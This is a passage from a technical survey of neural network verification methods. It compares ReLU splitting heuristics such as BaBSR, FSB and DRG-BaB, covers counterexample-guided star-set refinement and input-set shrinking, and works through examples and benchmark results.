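A split is useful when it tightens the relaxation in both cases. If it tightens neither, the verifier has to do the same proof twice, so ten such splits at the top of the search can multiply the remaining work by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

On the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), a verifier that doesn't recompute bounds can settle the query "y exceeds 0.6" with three subproblems, including the original, if it splits the first ReLU. If it starts with the second, it needs seven, because it then has to split the first in both cases. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a similar example in which one split immediately rules out a branch, while another yields only an inequality between two inputs.

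According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), an ideal splitting rule minimises the total time spent computing bounds, and the number of subproblems is often a good proxy for this. The time needed to choose each split also matters, because a rule that halves the number of subproblems but triples the time per subproblem makes the search slower.

### Width, estimated improvement and trial splits

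The simplest rule is to split the ReLU with the widest input range. It needs only the bounds the verifier already has, but it doesn't account for how much that ReLU affects the output.

BaBSR, a rule by Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each split would improve the bound on y. One backward pass through the network gives every ReLU a coefficient A, which measures how strongly the relaxed output depends on that ReLU's output. For a neuron with zero bias and input bounds l and u, the score when maximising y is

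A · |l|u/(u − l) if A > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The second factor is the triangle relaxation's largest error. If the bias isn't zero, the score also includes an estimate of how the constant part of the bound would change.

Reluplex, Planet, reluBaB and Neurify (a verifier that ranks ReLUs by gradients) solved none of the easy properties of convolutional MNIST networks within 100 seconds, while BaBSR did well. The tight bounds that had helped reluBaB on ACAS Xu took too long to compute on the MNIST networks. Bunel and colleagues credit BaBSR's success to its choice of splits and to stopping as soon as it finds a counterexample.

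BaBSR estimates the effect of splitting one neuron while holding everything else fixed. If neurons in the same layer are strongly correlated, splitting one also changes the bounds of the others, which the estimate does not account for. BaBSR was one of the weakest ReLU-splitting methods on networks built to have such correlations. Bunel and colleagues also suspect that the estimates become less reliable after many splits.

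BaBSR picks the second ReLU on the small network, although splitting the first is more useful. The first ReLU scores 0.5. The second has a bias of −1 and scores 0.75, because the score includes the change in the constant term but not the accompanying change in slope.

A more accurate rule would try every possible split and compare the resulting bounds, but this takes too long with thousands of ReLUs. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced filtered smart branching (FSB), which tries only a shortlist, in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021). FSB takes up to two candidates from each layer. One has the highest value of a modified BaBSR score that favours splits with an improvement in both cases, and the other has the highest product of coefficient and largest error. FSB then computes quick bounds for both cases of each candidate and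 chooses the split whose worse case has the best bound. On the small network, both scores select the first ReLU.

FSB is a hard baseline for a new rule to beat. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that a variant of it is now the default rule in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that grew out of β-CROWN. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked two splits ahead for the first five rounds, then returned to FSB. On the UNSAT image queries that needed branching, this made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on average and let it solve two more queries.

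### Three ways to get a counterexample from a relaxation

To use a spurious counterexample, the verifier first has to find one. Li and colleagues consider three ways.

A linear program over the relaxation gives the most precise answer, an input that maximizes the relaxed output. On the small network, this input is x = 0.5. But waiting for a linear program solver would slow down a GPU-based verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

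A gradient attack is faster, but it searches the real network. If it succeeds, it settles the query. If it fails, it returns an input on which the property holds. This input need not violate the property in the relaxation either, so it may not show where the relaxation is too loose.

DRG-BaB finds a spurious counterexample in a third way, which needs almost no extra computation. Bound propagation ends with a linear upper bound, y ≤ w·x + b, which is largest at a corner of the input box. To find that corner, the verifier sets each input to its upper limit if its coefficient in w is positive and to its lower limit otherwise. (Li and colleagues minimise a safety margin instead of maximising y, so the signs in their paper are reversed.) The verifier then tests this corner, x*, on the real network. If the bound at x* exceeds c but x* isn't a genuine counterexample, it is a spurious one.

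De Palma and colleagues had already run the real network on such inputs, which they took from their bound computation using the same corner formula for boxes. Bunel and colleagues had done the same with the linear program's solution. Both verifiers used the input only to look for a genuine counterexample and chose the next split by other means.

### From the counterexample to a score

DRG stands for directional relaxation gap. Let z be the input that a neuron receives when the real network runs on x*. If the neuron's coefficient A is positive, the bound uses the upper side of its triangle, and the gap between the relaxed and true values is

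g(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l) − max(0, z).

The gap g(z) is zero at both ends of the neuron's range and largest at z = 0. The neuron's score is A · g(z) if A is positive and 0 otherwise. DRG-BaB splits the unstable ReLU with the highest score.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons whose coefficients are both 1. The wide neuron has inputs in [−2, 18] and the narrow one has inputs in [−4, 4], so their ranges have widths 20 and 8. At x*, the wide neuron receives 8 and has a relaxed value of 0.9 × 8 + 1.8 = 9, so its gap is 1. The narrow neuron receives 0 and has a relaxed value of 2, so its gap is 2. A rule based on width would split the wide neuron, while DRG-BaB splits the narrow one.

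This example counts against choosing neurons by width, but not against BaBSR. The largest possible error of the triangle relaxation is 2 for the narrow neuron and 1.8 for the wide one, so with zero biases BaBSR would also choose the narrow neuron. If the narrow neuron's input at x* were 3, its gap there would be only 0.5, and DRG-BaB would choose the wide neuron while BaBSR would still choose the narrow one.

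There is a good reason to multiply the coefficient by the gap. Before any splits, the propagated bound at x* exceeds the true output by exactly

Σ |A| · gap,

where the sum runs over all unstable neurons. For a neuron with a negative coefficient, the gap is the distance between the ReLU and the lower line αz. Each product is therefore that neuron's share of the total error at x*.

DRG-BaB ignores the shares of neurons with negative coefficients. Li and colleagues argue that the verifier can already reduce these neurons' errors by tuning the slope α, whereas the upper side of the triangle is fixed until l or u changes. The triangle's shape supports this argument, since its lower boundary is the ReLU itself. A linear program that minimizes a neuron's output therefore gives it the correct value.

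### Fewer branches on most queries, but not on average

Li and colleagues built DRG-BaB into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB on robustness queries for one MNIST network and three CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) traces a benchmark with these three names to Lu and Kumar's work on learning where to split. Each entry below gives the results for BaBSR, DRG-BaB and FSB, in that order.

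| Network | Mean branches | Median branches | Mean time (s) | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 / 8 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 9.80 / 7.07 / 10.27 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 / 52,884 / 19,768 | 5 / 4 / 3 | 25.18 / 30.90 / 19.61 | 3 / 4 / 2 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 / 48,757 / 34,936 | 52 / 50 / 32 | 40.66 / 29.37 / 26.11 | 5 / 4 / 3 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 / 996 / 651 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 8.53 / 9.64 / 8.40 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

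The most striking result is on Deep, where the mean number of branches fell from 1,699 to 8. The typical query changed much less, since half of the queries needed at most one branch even with BaBSR. A few hard queries must therefore account for most of BaBSR's mean. The time fell by only 28% because most of it was spent on work other than branching. The medians of 0 and 1 are slightly odd, because a splitting rule has no effect on a query that the verifier solves before the first split. The difference may depend on how the tool counts branches.

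On Wide, DRG-BaB averaged 52,884 branches, compared with 33,533 for BaBSR, and one more query in a hundred timed out. But it needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the queries and no more time on 93%. These percentages include ties, which are probably common because the median query needs only four or five branches.

DRG-BaB showed no gain on MNIST, where an attack or the initial bounds settled most queries and left few splits to choose. It matched or beat BaBSR's time on only 44% of these queries, and Li and colleagues attribute the small slowdown to computing the corner and the gaps.

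FSB had the lowest mean number of branches on every network and the lowest mean time on all except Deep. DRG-BaB had a lower *median* time than FSB on all four networks, so it seems to be faster on easy queries and slower on hard ones. Li and colleagues treat FSB as a reference rather than a direct competitor, since its trial splits take more computation and memory. But α,β-CROWN uses a variant of FSB by default, so FSB is the more relevant comparison for users of that tool.

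### What the coefficient and the corner contribute

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the score one at a time. Each entry is the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets.

| Version of the score | CIFAR-10 Deep | CIFAR-10 Wide |
|---|---|---|
| DRG-BaB | 8 (0) | 52,884 (4) |
| real network's gradient instead of A | 310,939 (44) | 695,209 (984,787) |
| gap at the centre of the input box | 11 (0) | 79,847 (4) |
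| height of the upper line at z = 0 | 11,385 (0) | 96,097 (3) |

Replacing the coefficient was by far the most harmful change. The real network's gradient doesn't pass through an inactive ReLU, so a neuron can appear irrelevant at x* even when the relaxed output depends heavily on it.

The evidence for the corner is weaker. Measuring the gap at the centre of the box, without any counterexample, worked almost as well on Deep. On Wide it had the same median as DRG-BaB and differed only in the mean. The last version ignores location and uses the upper line's height at z = 0, which is the triangle's largest error. This makes it close to BaBSR's score for neurons with zero bias. On Wide, its median was slightly lower than DRG-BaB's, but its mean was much higher.

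Li and colleagues also tested the decision to ignore errors on the lower side of the triangle by comparing DRG-BaB with a symmetric version that counts errors on both sides.

| Network | Mean branches, symmetric | Mean branches, DRG-BaB | Total time (s), symmetric / DRG-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Base | 43,855 | 578 | 9,965 / 2,939 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 1,334 | 227 | 4,614 / 3,092 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 976 | 9 | 790 / 707 |

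Across the three networks, DRG-BaB needed fewer branches on 124 queries, the same number on 167, and more on one. This is the most consistent result of the ablations, and it doesn't depend on a few hard queries. The paper's totals cover only Wide and Deep.

On Wide, DRG-BaB averaged 52,884 branches in the main comparison but only 227 in this one, because the branch counts here cover only the queries that both versions solved. They exclude the timeouts, which have the largest search trees. The times include every query. Dividing the total time by the mean time gives 100 queries per network, and DRG-BaB failed on four of those for Wide. If the other 96 averaged about 227 branches, those four must have averaged around 1.3 million each.

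A single timeout can therefore add about 13,000 to the mean. One or two hard queries would be enough to explain why DRG-BaB did worse than BaBSR on Wide, and might also explain its success on Deep. Comparing the two methods on only the queries both solved would help, but Li and colleagues report such averages only for the symmetric version.

### When every score is zero

The small network shows how the corner can fail to identify a loose relaxation. For the query "y exceeds 0.6", propagation gives the bound

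y ≤ (½ − 2α)x + ½ + α, for x in [−1, 1].

The corner is x = 1 if α is below ¼ and x = −1 if α is above ¼. The first ReLU's input is x, so both corners are at the ends of its input range, where its gap is zero. The second ReLU has a negative coefficient, so DRG-BaB gives it a score of zero by definition. The two scores therefore tie at zero, although at x = 0.5 the first ReLU's relaxed value is 0.75 and its true value is 0.5. Li and colleagues don't describe a fallback rule for such ties.

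The symmetric version would do no better. With α = 0, the bound at x = 1 is 1, but the true output is 0. All of this error comes from the lower line of the second ReLU, so the symmetric version would split that ReLU, which is the less useful choice.

Tuning α perfectly doesn't help either. At α = ¼, the coefficient of x is zero and the bound is 0.75 everywhere, so every x, including 0.5, is a maximiser, but the formula still returns a corner. In larger networks too, if the best propagated bound equals the linear program's maximum, its coefficient is zero for every input that the linear program places strictly inside its range. Near that optimum, the sign of such a coefficient may depend on when the tuning stops.

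The problem is extreme when there is just one input, because every neuron in the first hidden layer then reaches the ends of its range at the two ends of the input interval, where its triangle has no error. With more inputs, a neuron reaches an end of its range only at a corner that matches the signs of all its weights or reverses them all. For example, if a neuron receives x₁ + x₂ and both inputs lie in [−1, 1], the corner (1, −1) gives z = 0, where the gap is largest. With thousands of pixels, a corner rarely puts a neuron at an end of its range.

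This failure is therefore less of a concern for the image networks that Li and colleagues tested. They left out ACAS Xu because splitting the input box works well there, so their results give little evidence of how the corner performs with five inputs.

### Earlier splits and returning counterexamples

After several splits, the corner may lie outside the verifier's current subproblem. Li and colleagues define a subproblem as the inputs that satisfy all earlier split constraints, but their formula for x* optimises over the whole input box.

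Suppose the verifier has made the second ReLU of the small network inactive, which requires x ≤ 0.5. With β-CROWN, the bound from Wang and colleagues, and the old input bounds, this case has

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β(1 − 2x).

The multiplier β lowers the bound at inputs that break the constraint, but doesn't exclude them. If β is less than ¼, the corner is x = 1, which belongs to the other case.

This can't cause a wrong SAT answer. The corner is always an allowed input for the original query, so if the real network breaks the property there, the counterexample is genuine. But if the counterexample is spurious, the verifier measures the gaps at an input it has already excluded, and may choose a split to correct an error that doesn't affect the current case. A linear program would respect the constraint in this example. But for a ReLU deeper in the network, it guarantees only that the relaxed values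 satisfy the constraint, and the real network may put that ReLU in the other phase.

One split doesn't always exclude the spurious behaviour from both new subproblems, although Li and colleagues write that it does. In their example, the two gaps raise the relaxed output at x* by 1 + 2 = 3. If the true output is 0.5 below the threshold and no other neuron contributes, the relaxed output is 2.5 above it. Splitting the narrow neuron removes 2, which leaves the relaxed output 0.5 above the threshold, so x* still violates the property in the relaxation.

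The merging tool NARv prevents the same spurious counterexample from returning by undoing merge steps until that counterexample no longer exceeds the threshold. DRG-BaB makes one split and computes new bounds. It may then find the same corner as a counterexample again, but only finitely many times, because every split fixes the phase of a neuron.

### Was earlier branching blind?

Li and colleagues call earlier branch and bound "blind refinement" because its rules don't use the spurious counterexample. This fairly describes how the width rule, BaBSR and FSB choose splits, but other exact verifiers had already been using spurious counterexamples for years.

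Reluplex (2017) already split the ReLUs that it had repaired too often, which Katz and colleagues call "problematic". The survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes this as splitting guided by how often each ReLU constraint is violated. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example of the same idea, in which the solver splits the ReLU that caused a conflict in its local search rather than the one that caused none.

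The method in *PEREGRiNN* (2020) is closer to DRG-BaB and already used the spurious solution to guide its splits. It solves a linear program that minimizes a weighted sum of the neurons' slack, where a neuron's slack is how far its relaxed output is above its input. The weights push the slack towards the earliest layer that still has unsettled ReLUs. Among the ReLUs in that layer whose relaxed output is wrong, PEREGRiNN splits the one with the most slack. In an ablation on MNIST, this rule proved more properties in a given time than choosing at random or choosing the least slack.

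Marabou uses a related rule called pseudo-impact. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić et al., 2022) defines the error of a ReLU with input z and relaxed output a as the smaller of a and a − z. The errors sum to zero exactly when the relaxed solution is a genuine counterexample. On the small network, the linear program returns x = 0.5 with outputs of 0.75 and 0, so the errors are 0.25 and 0. The nonzero error correctly identifies the first ReLU, which DRG-BaB's corner misses.

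The DeepSoI algorithm tries to reduce the total error to zero. It assumes a phase for each ReLU, minimises the corresponding sum of errors with a linear program, and then reverses the assumed phase of one ReLU at random. It always accepts a change that lowers the minimum, and sometimes accepts one that raises it to avoid getting stuck. For each ReLU, it keeps a running average of how much reversing the phase changes the minimum. If the search finds no genuine counterexample, Marabou splits the ReLU with the highest average. Near the top of the search tree, where the averages are still unreliable, it uses a fixed order instead.

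DRG-BaB adds a way to use the counterexample in a verifier that propagates bounds on a GPU without solving linear programs. It also weights each error by its effect on the output and ignores errors that tuning can reduce.

Davis and colleagues compared BaBSR with pseudo-impact inside Marabou, with a 30-minute limit. NAP contains queries about patterns of active neurons, and NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems. The table shows how many queries each heuristic solved.

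| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | Pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 19 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 82 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 neurons | 500 | 183 | 130 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 405 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 298 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 240 |

Each rule did better on three of the six benchmarks, and overall BaBSR solved 1,192 queries and pseudo-impact solved 1,174. Pseudo-impact, which uses the errors in a failed candidate, was no more reliable here than BaBSR, a quick estimate that ignores them.

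## Refining sets of reachable values

A verifier can compute the whole set of values that each layer can produce from the allowed inputs, instead of bounding one output. If the last layer's set contains no output above c, the query is UNSAT. Here the verifier approximates the sets and refines them by computing some steps exactly.

### Star sets

A star set consists of a centre p, some generator vectors g₁, …, gₖ, and linear inequalities on the coefficients α₁, …, αₖ. It contains every point

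p + α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ

whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, explain how to pass such a set through a network.

A layer's weighted sums are easy to compute exactly on a star. If the layer computes Wv + b, the centre p becomes Wp + b, each generator g becomes Wg, and the inequalities stay the same. In the small network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), the inputs from −1 to 1 form a star with centre 0, one generator equal to 1, and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The first layer computes x and 2x − 1, so the new centre is (0, −1) and the new generator is (1, 2). The new star is the line segment from (−1, −3) to (1, 1).

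For each unstable neuron, the exact analysis cuts the star in two where the neuron's input is zero. This takes only one new inequality per half, because the input is a linear function of the coefficients. The positive half stays as it is. In the negative half, the analysis sets that neuron's entry to 0 in the centre and in every generator. It drops any half that turns out to be empty. The small network ends up with three stars:

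| Coefficient | Values after the ReLUs | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.5 | (α, 0) | α |
| 0.5 ≤ α ≤ 1 | (α, 2α − 1) | 1 − α |

These are the network's linear pieces again, so n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ stars.

An exact analysis can trace every unsafe output back to an input because the coefficients keep the same meaning in every layer. For example, if the third star contains y = 0.45, then α = 0.55. Substituting this α into the input star gives x = 0.55, a counterexample to the claim that y never exceeds 0.4.

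For each unstable neuron, the approximate analysis adds a new coefficient for the ReLU's output, constrained by the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation, instead of cutting the star. The result is always a single star, with at most n extra coefficients and 3n extra inequalities. Maximising y over this star means solving the same linear program as in the triangle relaxation, so the small network's maximum is again 0.75.

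The new coefficients no longer correspond to inputs, so an unsafe point in the relaxed star may be spurious.

### Tracing a counterexample back

*Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) combines the two analyses. Its method runs the approximate analysis first. If the final star contains an unsafe output, the method traces that output backwards through the network to find the approximate step that introduced it. It then replaces that step with an exact cut and recomputes everything after it.

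One of Link's examples has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two neurons:

a₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 1), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 1).

The safety condition amounts to the query "y exceeds 3", where y = 2a₂ − a₁. The exact analysis produces four stars, none of which contains a counterexample. The relaxed star contains counterexamples, so the approximate analysis is inconclusive.

The true maximum is 2, but the relaxed star allows y = 4.5, with a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 2.25. Suppose the solver returns this point. The method undoes the ReLU steps in reverse order, starting with the second neuron. A positive ReLU output equals its input, so that neuron's input must be 2.25 when a₁ is 0. But a₁ can be 0 only if 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, and then x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 is at most 1. The star before this step therefore contains no such point, so the second neuron's relaxation introduced the error.

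The method splits the star at the second neuron. There, y is at most 2 where the neuron is active and at most 0 where it is inactive. The method therefore returns UNSAT after one refinement, with two stars instead of four, and the first neuron can stay relaxed. If the method had traced the point all the way to the input star, it would have found a genuine counterexample.

Replacing an approximate step with an exact one is a case split, so Link's method is a form of branch and bound that uses the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split. DRG-BaB also does this, but it scores all the neurons at one input, while Link's method looks for a step where the trace breaks off.

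### When tracing blames the wrong neuron

A trace can stop early even when the network can produce the output, because a ReLU output of 0 could have come from any input at or below zero, and the solver has to choose one. Suppose the query on the small network is "y exceeds 0.4" and the solver returns y = 0.45, with a₁ = 0.45 and a₂ = 0.

Undoing the second ReLU requires only 2x − 1 ≤ 0. The solver might choose x = 0, which makes the second neuron's input −1, while the relaxed first ReLU can still output 0.45. Undoing the first ReLU then requires both x = 0.45 and 2x − 1 = −1, which is impossible. The method attributes the failure to the first ReLU and refines it, although x = 0.45 is a genuine counterexample.

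This mistake can't produce a wrong answer, but it wastes a round. Link introduced layer-at-a-time tracing to reduce the number of solver calls, but it also avoids this mistake because it undoes both ReLUs together, and x = 0.45 satisfies both x = 0.45 and 2x − 1 ≤ 0. In a deeper network, the mistake can still happen between layers, because the solver fixes one set of values for a layer before moving to the previous one.

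### Choosing what to replace

When a layer can't be traced as a whole, the method has to find the neuron responsible. Link tried four ways:

- undo one neuron at a time;
- use binary search, halving the range of possible neurons with each solver call;
- check neurons blamed in earlier rounds first, then use binary search;
- use the solver's *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory, to decide where to look next.

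On a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, undoing one neuron at a time took 572 tracing attempts and 49 minutes. Binary search took 87 attempts and 11 minutes. Checking earlier culprits first reduced this to 75 attempts and about nine minutes. Using unsatisfiable cores took only 48 attempts but ten minutes, because computing the cores also takes time.

Running time also depends on which steps the method keeps exact. When the basic method makes a step exact, it recomputes all later steps approximately, including any it had made exact before, so spurious counterexamples it had already excluded can return. Link's best rule computes a neuron exactly in every round after that neuron has caused a spurious counterexample. On the same network, this rule cut the time with unsatisfiable cores from ten minutes to just over five.

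The method is exact because, in the worst case, it makes every step exact. It also avoids rounding errors by using Z3, which stores each number as a fraction of two whole numbers of any length. Some counterexamples had hundreds of digits, which slowed the solver down. Link asked for shorter ones, but that made even easy queries too slow to finish.

### Measured times

Link tested the method on eight networks that keep a drone hovering at a chosen altitude. Each has 12 inputs, and the queries let every input vary by up to 0.01. The table gives times in seconds, with a one-hour limit. The approximate analysis alone settled none of the queries.

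| Hidden layers | Approximate only | Star-set CEGAR | Exact only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 16 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 13.1 |
| 64, 32 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| 128, 64 | 24.3 | 87.4 | 159.4 |
| 256, 128 | 105.0 | 1,555.6 | timeout |
| 32, 16, 8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 64, 32, 16 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 128, 64, 32 | 43.2 | 314.3 | 139.5 |
| 256, 128, 64 | 77.2 | 286.7 | 94.2 |

CEGAR was faster on three networks and slower on five. Even this comparison slightly favours CEGAR, because Link chose the best combination of rules on the same eight networks.

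The number of solver calls doesn't fully explain the running times. On the network with layers of 128, 64 and 32, CEGAR made 45 checks and the exact analysis made 88, yet CEGAR took more than twice as long. Link attributes this to relaxed stars making each check harder. On this network, the relaxed stars had 13 to 20 coefficients and 31 to 48 inequalities, while the exact stars had 12 coefficients and 29 to 32 inequalities. Recomputing the later layers after each refinement probably also took a large share of the time, since a single approximate pass took 43 seconds.

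The exact analysis was always faster on the three networks with genuine counterexamples. It followed one star to the output before starting the next, so it could stop at the first unsafe one. CEGAR first had to complete an approximate pass and then trace and refine.

When Link let the inputs vary by up to 0.1, CEGAR finished none of the eight queries within an hour. The exact analysis finished one, on the smallest network, in 38 minutes using 2,660 stars. CEGAR's stars had grown to more than 30 coefficients and 80 inequalities before it ran out of time on that network.

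### nnenum

Stanley Bak's exact verifier nnenum also mixes approximate and exact steps but does not trace counterexamples. It switches between approximation levels and, according to Link, refines the analysis by making the first approximate step exact. That step may be a worse one to refine than a step found by tracing, but choosing it requires no solver calls. Link doesn't compare the two tools, so his results can't show whether tracing is worth the extra time.

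The exact approach works well on some networks and badly on others. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) lists the results of the 2024 verification competition. On ACAS Xu, nnenum solved 99.5% of the queries and α,β-CROWN solved 100%. On two benchmarks with image networks, nnenum solved 14.4% and 46%, while α,β-CROWN solved 87.8% and 98%.

### Piecewise-linear units other than ReLU

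Star sets can handle any unit whose graph consists of a few straight pieces. Antal and colleagues worked out the exact and approximate steps for four more units, and Link extended his tracing method to the same four:

| Unit | Output for input z | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| leaky ReLU | z if z ≥ 0, otherwise γz, with γ between 0 and 1 | 2 |
| hard tanh | z, limited to the range from p to q | 3 |
| hard sigmoid | rises in a straight line from 0 at p to 1 at q, and is flat elsewhere | 3 |
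| unit step | one constant below v, another from v upwards | 2 |

The exact analysis cuts the star into one part for each piece, so n hard tanh units can produce up to 3ⁿ stars. The approximate analysis uses the smallest convex region containing the graph. For a leaky ReLU with input bounds l < 0 < u, this is a triangle with corners (l, γl), (0, 0) and (u, u). For a hard tanh whose input range covers all three pieces, it is a four-sided region with corners (l, p), (p, p), (u, q) and (q, q).

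Tracing is simplest for the leaky ReLU because each output comes from exactly one input. The solver doesn't have to choose between inputs, so the mistake described above can't occur. The other units have flat pieces, where many inputs give the same output.

The unit step is awkward to analyze because it jumps at v. Link's exact analysis includes the point z = v in both halves, so one half gives it an output that the unit never produces there. This affects only inputs exactly at the jump. His list of cases also swaps the two constants when all of a neuron's inputs lie on the same side of the jump. This may be a misprint, but a tool that copied it would compute the wrong sets.

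Link tested these units on a network that decides whether a sonar echo came from rock or metal. The network has 60 inputs and uses ReLU, hard sigmoid and step units. For most of the 208 queries, the exact and approximate analyses performed the same computation, so there was nothing to refine. CEGAR was faster than the exact analysis on only two of the ten queries where they differed. On one query with a genuine counterexample, CEGAR took 17 minutes and the exact analysis took 7 seconds, although CEGAR made only four tracing attempts.

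On a small thermostat network with ReLU and step units, CEGAR was faster on three of four queries, but all the times were under half a second.

Antal and colleagues also cover inputs without an upper or lower bound. The exact steps stay the same, but the approximate ones need different regions, since a triangle needs two finite bounds. They had not implemented this part.

### Feeding the unsafe outputs back

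A set of reachable values covers every value the network might produce, but the verifier needs only the part that could contain a counterexample. It can therefore add the condition y ≥ c, which every counterexample must satisfy, to the relaxed problem and recompute the bounds of every neuron.

Planet does this once, before its search starts. Spurious region guided refinement, a method by Pengfei Yang and colleagues (2021), does it repeatedly. It takes the part of the relaxed output set that violates the property, uses linear programs to tighten the neuron bounds for that part, and reruns the approximate analysis with the new bounds. If that part becomes empty, it was entirely spurious, and the method has excluded all its points at once rather than one counterexample at a time.

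Refinement can prove properties that a single approximate pass can't, but the tightening can also stall. Suppose y is the sum of the outputs of four copies of the small network, each with its own input in [−1, 1]. Each copy's output is at most 0.5, so the true maximum of y is 2, but the relaxation allows each output to reach 0.75, which gives a maximum of 3.

For the query "y exceeds 2.2", the new condition doesn't tighten any neuron's bounds. Even if one copy contributes 0, the other three can still reach 2.25 in the relaxation, so each input can still lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The query is UNSAT, but repeating the step never proves it because the bounds stay the same.

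Splitting the first ReLU of one copy allows further bound tightening. If that ReLU is inactive, its copy contributes at most 0, so each of the others must contribute at least 0.7. Their inputs must then be at least 0.4, so their first ReLUs are active and the maximum falls to 1.5. If the split ReLU is active, two rounds of tightening show that the other first ReLUs are active too, and the maximum falls to 2. Bound tightening therefore needs case splits to be exact, but it can make each split far more effective.

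### Shrinking the input set without linear programs

Solving linear programs for every neuron is slow and does not suit a GPU. Koller and colleagues' new verifier in the CORA toolbox instead uses only matrix operations to propagate the unsafe condition back to the inputs.

They use zonotopes, which are star sets whose only constraints are that every coefficient lies between −1 and 1. A zonotope can't represent a triangle, so the method encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). It adds a new coefficient for the distance between them. The output then has the form

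y = p + Σ gᵢβᵢ + Σ hⱼεⱼ,

where the βᵢ describe the input and the εⱼ describe the approximation errors. Since no εⱼ exceeds 1 in size, y ≥ c is possible only if

Σ gᵢβᵢ ≥ c − p − Σ |hⱼ|.

This is a linear condition on the input alone. The verifier can discard every input that breaks it, because those inputs are certainly safe.

In an example by Koller and colleagues, the output is y = 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2 and is unsafe if it is at least 1.5, which means β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. Because β₂ is at least −1, β₁ must be at least 0, and because β₁ is at most 1, β₂ must be at most 0. Only a quarter of the input box remains. The verifier then passes this smaller box through the network, where it may find tighter bounds and discard more inputs.

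Parallel lines bound a ReLU more loosely than a triangle does, and sometimes the resulting bounds are too loose to rule out any inputs. On the small network, the first ReLU contributes x/2 and the second subtracts x/2, apart from constants and errors. The input cancels out, so the upper bound on y is 0.75 for every x. For the query "y exceeds 0.6", the method therefore can't discard any inputs, although Planet's linear programs narrowed the input range to [0.2, 0.6]. Splitting the input range in half at 0 settles the query immediately.

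The verifier therefore combines this step with branch and bound. It splits either an input range or a ReLU, choosing based on how strongly each split affects the size of the output set. It shrinks each new input set up to eight times and keeps only a box around the result. It also approximates these boxes. On 45 ACAS Xu queries, using exact boxes from linear programs took 823 seconds and produced 277.0 subproblems on average, while using approximate boxes took one second and produced 277.6.

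The next table compares the verifier without and with input shrinking. The averages cover only queries that both versions solved.

| Benchmark | Solved (%) | Mean subproblems | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99.5 / 99.5 | 1,611 / 652 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 80.8 / 89.2 | 4,402 / 1,529 | 1.6 / 0.3 |
| Collins (equipment maintenance) | 100 / 100 | 3.5 / 1.5 | 8.6 / 0.1 |
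| Dist-shift (changes in data) | 98.6 / 98.6 | 64.8 / 6.4 | 0.6 / 0.2 |
| Cora (images) | 40.0 / 81.1 | 3.5 / 1 | 4.9 / 0.1 |
| Metaroom (images) | 93.0 / 97.0 | 18.8 / 18.5 | 7.6 / 1.1 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 100 / 100 | 38.0 / 31.5 | 0.4 / 0.7 |
| TLLVerify (lattice networks) | 100 / 100 | 117.6 / 110.8 | 18.7 / 36.1 |

Shrinking reduced the number of subproblems on every benchmark, but it made the average query slower on three of them. Those three have only two to five inputs, so halving the input box already works well.

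Most of the newly solved queries were SAT. On the Cora image networks (unrelated to the toolbox of the same name), genuine counterexamples rose from 54 to 128, while proofs stayed at 18. On SafeNLP, the verifier found 77 more counterexamples and 13 more proofs. This pattern makes sense because discarding safe inputs leaves a smaller region in which to look for an unsafe one.

Koller and colleagues' verifier solved as many queries as the best tool in the 2024 competition on four of the eight benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved more on the other four, with the largest gap on SafeNLP, where it solved every query. Koller and colleagues ran their verifier on a laptop with less graphics memory than the competition's servers, so the comparison isn't biased in their favour.

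Keeping only a box after each split saves memory but weakens the guarantee that the search will end. Suppose a ReLU receives x₁ + x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1], and the verifier splits it into active and inactive cases. The active case is a triangle, but the smallest box around that triangle is the original square. Unless the unsafe condition also excludes part of the region, the verifier gains nothing from the split and has to solve the same problem twice. Splitting the input ranges instead always makes progress, but it may never finish if the true maximum equals the threshold.

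## Finding genuine counterexamples sooner

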